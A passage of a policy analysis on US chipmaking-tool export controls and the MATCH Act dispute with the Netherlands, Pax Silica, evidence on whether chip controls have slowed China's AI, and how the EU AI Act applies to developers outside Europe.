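Under these rules, BIS can decide how hard to press an ally. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would remove much of that discretion. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

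EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) notes that the bill reaches further than the Dutch rules by covering more DUV machines, as well as support for machines that Chinese factories already own. Support may matter more than new sales. An immersion machine prints hundreds of silicon wafers an hour to within a couple of nanometres, but it stays that accurate only if engineers keep adjusting it and replacing worn parts. Although a government can't recall a machine it allowed to be exported in 2021, it can still block spare lenses and software updates.

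The bill's Senate sponsors, Republicans Jim Risch and Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim, presented it as a way to level the playing field for American technology. They have a point about fairness, because Lam Research and Applied Materials must turn down Chinese orders that a foreign rival may be free to accept. But the argument fits etching and deposition tools much better than lithography, where ASML has no American competitor and the case for the bill has to rest on security.

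The deadline also creates a problem for the sponsors, because five months' notice would give Chinese factories time to order spare parts and whatever machines ASML had in stock, as they did in 2023. New immersion machines take a long time to build, which would limit the damage. But a shorter deadline would be harder on allies, whose governments have to draft rules and consult parliaments.

By June the bill had cleared a committee, and in the autumn its supporters tied it to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill almost every year, so it attracts proposals that might fail alone. The proposal may still be dropped from the defence bill. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thinks it is too broad and needs changes, and warned that it could slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for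 further limits on technology exports to China, and a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia chips has hardened the mood.

### What the allies say

The Dutch government's main objection to the bill is that each country should set its own export rules. "Extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners," a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico, as Stanciuc reports. Members of the Dutch parliament backed the government in November, and some called for protection at European level, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Prime Minister Jetten and Foreign Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma have promised to do everything in their power to stop the bill.

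Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, similarly said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. The Commission has less at stake legally than the Dutch government, since member states issue the licences. The EU has some legal defences against foreign rules of this kind, but it has never used them against American chip controls.

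Japan has as much reason to object, because the bill could affect Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. Nikon is the only company besides ASML that sells immersion machines of this class in any number. In 2023, Japan said its controls were its own and targeted nobody. It would find that position difficult to maintain if it tightened them within 150 days of an American law about China.

ASML's sales to China explain much of the Dutch alarm. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, argued in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in keeping these customers, and China has been funding its own lithography programme for years anyway.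 Still, a ban on servicing would give Chinese factories a much stronger reason to buy inferior local machines, because equipment they already own could stop working.

*Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes how cutting off ASML's servicing of machines in China could cause chip shortages elsewhere. In 2025 China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch-based company with factories in China, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Chinese factories that depend on ASML's engineers make similar everyday chips. If their machines failed, the countries that had cut off the service could run short too. How serious this would be depends on whether the final law separates factories making car chips from those making AI processors.

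### Pax Silica

While the US government pressed allies over chipmaking tools, it also invited them to join a group called Pax Silica. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January, and India, Finland and Sweden joined before the summer.

The Netherlands attended the Pax Silica launch but did not sign, saying it wanted to move with its European partners. Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* presents the EU's absence as a sign of the transatlantic rift under Trump. The Netherlands and the EU both joined at a summit in Washington on 23 June 2026. Ten countries, including Germany, Greece and Chile, joined that week, according to MLex, as cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026)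 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), though counts vary slightly depending on how sources treat the EU and Taiwan.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as part of the EU's "tech sovereignty", its effort to depend less on foreign technology. That reading is generous, because the sovereignty plans the Commission had unveiled only a fortnight earlier were also meant to reduce dependence on American suppliers, as The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* points out. France called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonise" Europe.

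The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They want to reduce excessive dependencies, counter dumping and overcapacity, and work together on minerals, energy, data centres and chips, but the verbs they use are "encourage", "seek" and "intend". The text mentions neither China nor export controls. The nearest it comes is a sentence that supports working together to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each member with its own policy. The Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement with no legal force.

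Little money has followed either. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of that, if any, had been spent. Howell's *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage* (2026) reports that the British Foreign Office told parliament it had made "no financial contribution".

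One project does bear on controls. In August the State Department invited bids of up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system to verify cargo with cryptography and AI, starting in Panama. It could help customs officers spot diversion, which is when controlled goods are passed on to users or countries without a licence. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award.

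Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, notes that critics find Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. These features also explain its fast growth, since a declaration with no obligations is easy to sign, and staying outside might mean missing American investment or goodwill. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch government had a more specific aim, which was to look like a reliable security partner and so persuade Congress that its existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Congress still went on considering the MATCH Act.

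### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the US tried to bring this loose group closer together. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, called its members to San Francisco, where ten of them signed a longer text: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department said the text gives the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", the Times of Oman reported.

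The baseline consists of two broad categories. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials, know-how and production methods whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both, and proposed five working groups:

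- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI technology

The fifth group is the natural place to discuss export controls. But the signatories have not agreed on a common control list or a binding system of restrictions on China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. Japan, for example, can sign the declaration and keep licensing its tools as before. Two categories also cover everything from lenses to seaports, so an exporter can learn little from them about which sales to refuse.

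European governments were more hesitant than in June. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that they complained about vague definitions, risks to their freedom to regulate and the American term "superintelligence". The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign later that week. The ten original signatories did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, where the chip supply chain has its two tightest bottlenecks.

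### What an ally gains and loses

A rough calculation shows why pressure works better than declarations. Suppose an ally's companies sell China $9 billion of contested machines a year, the upper estimate for ASML, and matching American rules would end those sales. Suppose also that a partial match would cost $3 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| The ally's choice | Yearly loss if the US accepts it | Yearly loss if the US applies its own rules | Who then decides on licences |
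|---|---|---|---|
| Match | $9 billion | Does not arise | The ally |
| Partly match | $3 billion | $9 billion | The US |
| Refuse | $0 | $9 billion | The US |

If the US never imposes its rules, refusing is cheapest. Suppose a partial match costs an ally $3 billion, but leaves a 10% chance that the US imposes its rules anyway and the loss is $9 billion. The expected loss is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9, or $3.6 billion. Refusing has the same expected loss when the chance of American action is 40%, because 0.4 × 9 is also 3.6. Above 40%, a partial match has the lower expected loss. The Netherlands chose something close to a partial match in 2023, when it restricted the newest immersion machines and kept selling older ones.

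The MATCH Act would make American action nearly certain if an ally refused to match the controls or matched them only in part. Refusing, partly matching and fully matching would then each cost about $9 billion, so the ally would have to decide on other grounds. If it matched, its own officials would handle licensing, and they may be more willing to approve a spare part. But Beijing would also hold the ally responsible and could retaliate against Dutch or Japanese companies. A government that expected to lose the sales anyway might prefer to let Washington impose the ban and take the blame. The Act could therefore stop the sales and still produce less cooperation than its sponsors want.

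The table leaves out security, which the allies also value. The Netherlands gains nothing from blocking the sale of a chipmaking machine if Japan's Nikon sells a similar one, so the two countries have good reason to act together, as they did in 2023. But if the Dutch do worry about China's military, they benefit from a blocked sale whichever government blocks it, which gives them another reason to leave that unpopular step to the US.

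### Alliance or coercion?

American officials of both parties often describe their policy as working with allies. If that is accurate, allies should have a real say in the rules and be able to decline to adopt them without penalty.

There is some evidence that the Netherlands and Japan made their own decisions about export controls. In 2023 the Dutch government gave parliament its own reasons for controls, including the risk that Dutch machines would help make advanced weapons. Japan chose its own list of controlled items and its own wording. For years, both governments kept their controls narrower than the American rules and kept their exemptions. In 2025 the Netherlands also extended its licensing requirements to some measuring and inspection equipment.

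The order of events suggests that the Netherlands was responding to American pressure more than to a shared fear of China. It withheld EUV machines from China in 2019 after American lobbying, restricted immersion machines after the US rules of 2022, and added older models after BIS had claimed authority over them. A shared fear of China could explain the first two decisions, but it explains the third poorly. American law already covered the older machines when they were bound for China's advanced factories, and the main effect of the Dutch rule was to give the licensing decision to the Dutch government.

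Washington has also used coercion to enforce such arrangements before. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by helping the Soviet Union obtain machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded in 1988 by banning Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years. Japan and Norway had agreed to CoCom's rules, however, whereas the MATCH Act would penalise companies whose governments had never accepted the rule being enforced.

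The term "alliance-based" therefore fits Pax Silica reasonably well, since its members join freely and promise little, but it describes the controls on chipmaking tools poorly. Allies accept part of the aim of those controls, but the US decides how far they must go and can overrule them if they stop short. The Elcano Royal Institute sees the same imbalance in Pax Silica's finances, which follow rules the US sets, and argues that Washington prefers to deal with European countries one by one, starting with the Netherlands. The costs are also unequal. Even if the State Department gave the whole $250 million fund to ASML, the money would cover less than 3% of the sales that the MATCH Act puts at risk.

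Allies still have some influence, but much of it now depends on persuading American legislators. Sjoerdsma went to Washington in June mainly to argue against the bill. In December he left a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates to return to Washington, with two days of talks planned on what a Dutch company may sell to China.

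## Have the chip controls slowed China's AI?

The dispute over ASML's machines matters only if controls on chips and chipmaking tools hold China back. The answer can differ depending on whether we measure how many chips China gets, how good its models are, or how fast its own chip industry grows. The evidence roughly suggests that China is short of chips but still produces good models, and that its chipmakers are growing partly because of the controls. This evidence is much firmer on chips than on models or industry.

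### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of its Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Epoch expects a much wider gap in computing power, with Huawei producing 880,000 H100-equivalents (a chip's TPP divided by that of an H100) and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimated range.

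Epoch AI based its figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips on the supply of memory, which is Huawei's most severe shortage. It estimates that 750,000 of the chips use a slower type of memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025, 240,000 use memory from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC, and 80,000 use other smuggled memory. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the US controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

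Even the 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese maker had high-bandwidth memory in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping some without naming its source. In September, Huawei brought forward its schedule for new chips but conceded that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

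SMIC, China's leading foundry, does not publish its yield, meaning the share of its chips that work. Huawei's designs offer a clue. Its 910C chip of 2025 contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 of 2026 contains two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the faultless share is:

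faultless share = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration, 26% of the larger pieces and 45% of the smaller ones would have no defects. SMIC also has no EUV machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

### China's share of the world's computing power

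Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%, largely because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to work out where chips ended up. It puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner and leaves out smuggled chips. On that count, Chinese companies' share was just over 5% at the end of 2025 and had been falling.

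*The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts the US share at 75% and China's at 15%. It cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve (2026), which warns that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and are lower bounds. Epoch AI's two measures also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what Chinese developers can use.

Single sites are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

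### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The paper reduces this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling becomes public (with a range of 10% to 80%). The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

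The dealer method comes from the think tank CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI sets the results side by side, in H100-equivalents with 90% ranges:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
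| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

All three rely on much of the same press reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often count goods in transit differently, but that alone can't easily explain a gap of about $3 billion.

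### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, but this does not prove that they went to China.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and BIS agents carried out a check in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead. The government did not publicly confirm the criminal investigation until November 2026, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported.

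By then the handling of the case had itself become a scandal. The Straits Times mentions reports that Commerce had knowingly ignored smuggling. Senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged the department's conduct, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). These remain allegations and questions, and the government's public statement accused neither Nvidia nor Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

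On 8 December, prosecutors charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with conspiring to break export controls. They allege that he financed servers for Megaspeed, helped ship them to China and used his own companies as a front (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Some chips allegedly went to a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive, and no court has tested the claims. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang broke the law.

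The new charges extend a March case against people at the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, which together account for about nine-tenths of the diverted chips on its list. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, the list counts them twice.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

Chinese companies could also buy some chips legally, but the rules kept changing. By April 2025 they had bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That month the US government began to require a licence for the chip, which stopped sales. It reversed this decision in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July. The most popular was the B200, which is far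 more powerful than the H20.

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200 to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The think tank IFP noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters still ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. The case-by-case review that BIS began in January 2026 still covers the H200 but not more powerful chips such as the B200.

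Actual sales are far smaller than the approvals. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), even though the number of licensed buyers was growing (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing loosened its import block. Each could buy up to 100,000 under its US licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that most must stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them. By November, the US had approved more than 879,000 AI chips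 for China, according to US records cited in an EconoTimes headline.

Reports about the licensing did further damage. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times found that Commerce had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, to assemble H200 servers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

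All this makes the controls harder to defend abroad. If Washington asks the Dutch government to give up ASML's sales to China, a Dutch minister can point to Nvidia's licences to sell there. Chinese buyers have seen Washington cut off a chip and restore it within three months, which gives them a good reason to order from Huawei even when Nvidia's product is better. This may explain the small number of H200 orders, but Beijing's import block explains it at least as well.

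### How far behind are Chinese models?

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. EconoTimes reports that a group of senators cited estimates that China's frontier AI as a whole was six to nine months behind.

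None of these gaps measures the effect of the controls. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though export controls do not keep chips from Amazon, so money, staff and strategy evidently matter too. Chinese developers also had smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips, so their results reflect controls that did not fully cut off their supply. The comparison also covers only public models, and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones they have not released.

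Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve, which a chip shortage should affect most. Six leading Chinese companies together earn about ten cents from AI for every dollar that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn, according to Epoch AI. Scarce computing power may be one reason, but low prices in China are probably another.

A small gap in quality can coexist with a large gap in chips because developers economise. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The usual approximation for the work involved is:

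operations = 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

Training LongCat on 35 trillion tokens, with 48 billion parameters active per token, takes about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10^25, operations. A model that used all its parameters for every token would need 33 times as many. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Meituan's cluster could complete the training in about 33 days and finds the company's account feasible. LongCat still performs below the leading models.

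Training a large AI model takes much longer on Chinese chips than on Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that a training run on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips (the range is 33 to 146 days) and about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. Slower chips also limit how many ideas a laboratory can try. Developers test many designs on a smaller scale before the final run, so that run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs.

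DeepSeek's experience supports the same conclusion. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham considers that four-to-one ratio fair for running a finished model, but puts it at eight or ten to one for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

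### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers may also have caught up by distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This saves some of the computing and experimentation that went into the stronger model. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, because only text crosses the border.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models in an advisory, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

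How much distillation has narrowed the gap is disputed. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed US official for the view in Washington that it is the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's explanation suits the US government because it explains Chinese progress without implying that the chip controls failed. If that view is right, the three-month gap understates how much the chip shortage has held China back, because its developers are copying results they could not have produced on their own. They would also find it hard to overtake the models they copy.

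### Has China's chip industry grown faster?

Huawei is selling more AI chips. It expects revenue of $12 billion from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said in the autumn that Huawei's Ascend chips were now outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Investors have also been enthusiastic about CXMT, a Chinese memory chipmaker, whose shares rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading.

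The controls both help and hurt China's chip industry. Limits on Nvidia's sales send customers to Huawei, while limits on memory and chipmaking tools restrict what Huawei can make for them. Beijing was also subsidising chipmakers years before 2022, and it has at times kept out Nvidia chips that Washington would have allowed in. Some of Huawei's growth would therefore have happened without the controls, though they surely strengthened the case in Beijing for self-reliance.

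Huawei may gain most in software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Developers who have to use Ascend chips will find the faults, and Huawei can fix them, much as Nvidia improved its own software with demanding customers. Epoch AI thinks this has only just begun. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and even in its optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces no more than 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output by then.

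### The case for and against

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power limits both training models and running them at scale. Their best evidence is that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, according to Cunningham, and that buyers on the black market can pay one and a half to two times the normal price. Cunningham replies that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design models but don't determine whether they can build them. He estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for most of a year, could support developing a model on the scale of Kimi K3.

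Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers do not aim for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and care more about putting AI to use (Chan, 2026). If so, a few months' delay in developing the most advanced models will matter less to them than a shortage of chips for everyday services.

Losing sales in China has hardly left Nvidia short of money for research, because demand elsewhere is strong. Opponents of the chip controls argue that lost revenue reduces what the company can spend on research, and its H20 sales did fall by $4 billion in a single quarter of 2025. But its data-centre computing revenue in the same quarter was $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

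They also say that the controls speed up China's switch to domestic chips. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia's AI Empire?* reports Jensen Huang's warning that Huawei "has got China covered" if the restrictions continue. Huang has a commercial interest in selling Nvidia's chips to China, and black-market prices weaken his claim, since few companies would pay a smuggler double if Huawei could meet their needs. His warning may be more accurate after 2028, when Chinese memory production should be much larger.

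The hardest objection to dismiss is that restricted chips still reach China. If a third of China's computing power was smuggled in, the controls have mostly raised the price of chips for the buyers with the best contacts. Supporters reply that China still has only about a tenth of the world's computing power, and that the remedy for leaks is better enforcement, such as the November rule on remote access. That rule also burdens legitimate data centres in Malaysia and Brazil.

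### What a proper counterfactual would need

By a rough calculation, China might have had more than twice as much AI computing power at the end of 2025 without the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips then made up 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. These shares imply that China had about 9% of the total, or about 2 million of 22 million H100-equivalents. Before the rules of October 2023, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its data-centre revenue in China and a few other restricted markets. If China had kept a 20% share of the same stock, it would have had 4.4 million.

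That calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Chinese companies were stockpiling in 2023, which inflated their share, and American companies have since increased their spending enormously for reasons unrelated to the controls. The Chinese government might also have restricted imports even without the controls.

A proper study would start with the chips each Chinese company bought, smuggled and rented, and estimate what it would have bought without the controls. It would also have to establish how much additional chips improve a given laboratory's models, and how much Beijing would have spent on its chipmakers anyway. Since there is no China without controls to compare with, the study could compare companies that had large stockpiles when each rule took effect with those that had few chips. If the controls matter, the companies with few chips should have fallen behind, after allowing for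 differences in staff and money. The companies hold the data for such a test but are unlikely to publish them, since a list of smuggled chips would help BIS cut off their suppliers.

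## How does the EU AI Act bind developers outside Europe?

The EU AI Act binds a foreign company only if the company has one of the links with Europe listed in Article 2. Unlike American chip controls, which limit what a developer can build, the Act mostly governs what a developer sells. A Chinese developer that trains a model on smuggled processors therefore has the same duties in Europe as a Californian developer that trains one on legal processors.

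The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system for its work.

### Who falls under Article 2

The first clause of *Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Korean firm that sells an employer in Lyon software for ranking job applicants is covered even if it has no office or server in Europe. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that commercial supply counts "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a Chinese company that lets Europeans download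 an open-weight model for free will usually fall under the Act too.

The second clause covers deployers in the EU, such as a Dutch bank that uses an American system. The third covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Without this clause, a European company could avoid the rules by sending the work abroad. For example, a German employer might send recorded interviews to an agency in India, which scores the applicants with Indian software. The Act applies to both the agency and the software's maker because the employer uses the scores in the EU, even if nobody has sold the software there.

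That is hard on the maker, which may not know where the agency's clients are. One of the Act's recitals (introductory explanations without binding force) refers more narrowly to output "intended to be used" in the EU. A court could rely on it to excuse a maker that had no reason to expect European customers.

The remaining clauses cover importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell AI under their own name as part of a product, representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the EU. The law firm Freshfields notes that the importer and distributor roles exist only for AI systems, not models. No European importer shares responsibility for a foreign model, so the Commission has to deal with its developer directly.

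The Act doesn't apply to a Canadian hospital that uses a Canadian diagnostic system on patients in Toronto, as long as nobody uses the results in the EU. This is true even if the patient is a French tourist, because the Act's scope doesn't depend on a patient's nationality.

The EU's claim to jurisdiction is easier to defend than the American claim over chips. A company can avoid the first clause by staying out of the European market, but a Malaysian data centre can hardly find advanced chips that are free of American technology. The clause on output is more open to objection, because a customer's decision to use a system's output in the EU can bring a foreign company under the Act.

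The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, but the EU has delayed most of those duties until December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For now, the Act affects foreign developers mainly through its rules on general-purpose models.

### What the developer of a model must do

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act lists four basic duties for model providers. They must document how they trained and tested the model and give this to the authorities on request. They must also tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and can't do. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have refused to let others mine their work for data. And they must publish a summary of the model's training content.

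A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it releases the model. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers requests from the Commission's AI Office. It must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act.

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

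| Duty | Ordinary model | Free, open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

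The open-source exemption applies only if the developer doesn't charge for the model and the licence lets anyone use, change and share it. It helps many Chinese developers, but not those with the strongest models.

### The two computing thresholds

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model with a billion parameters would reach that figure after about 17 trillion training tokens, by the approximation used earlier for Meituan's LongCat 2.0 (6 × parameters in use × training tokens). The threshold is only a guide, so the category may exclude a large model that can do just one narrow task and include a smaller but versatile one.

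The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if more than 10^25 operations were used to train it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected at that scale, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

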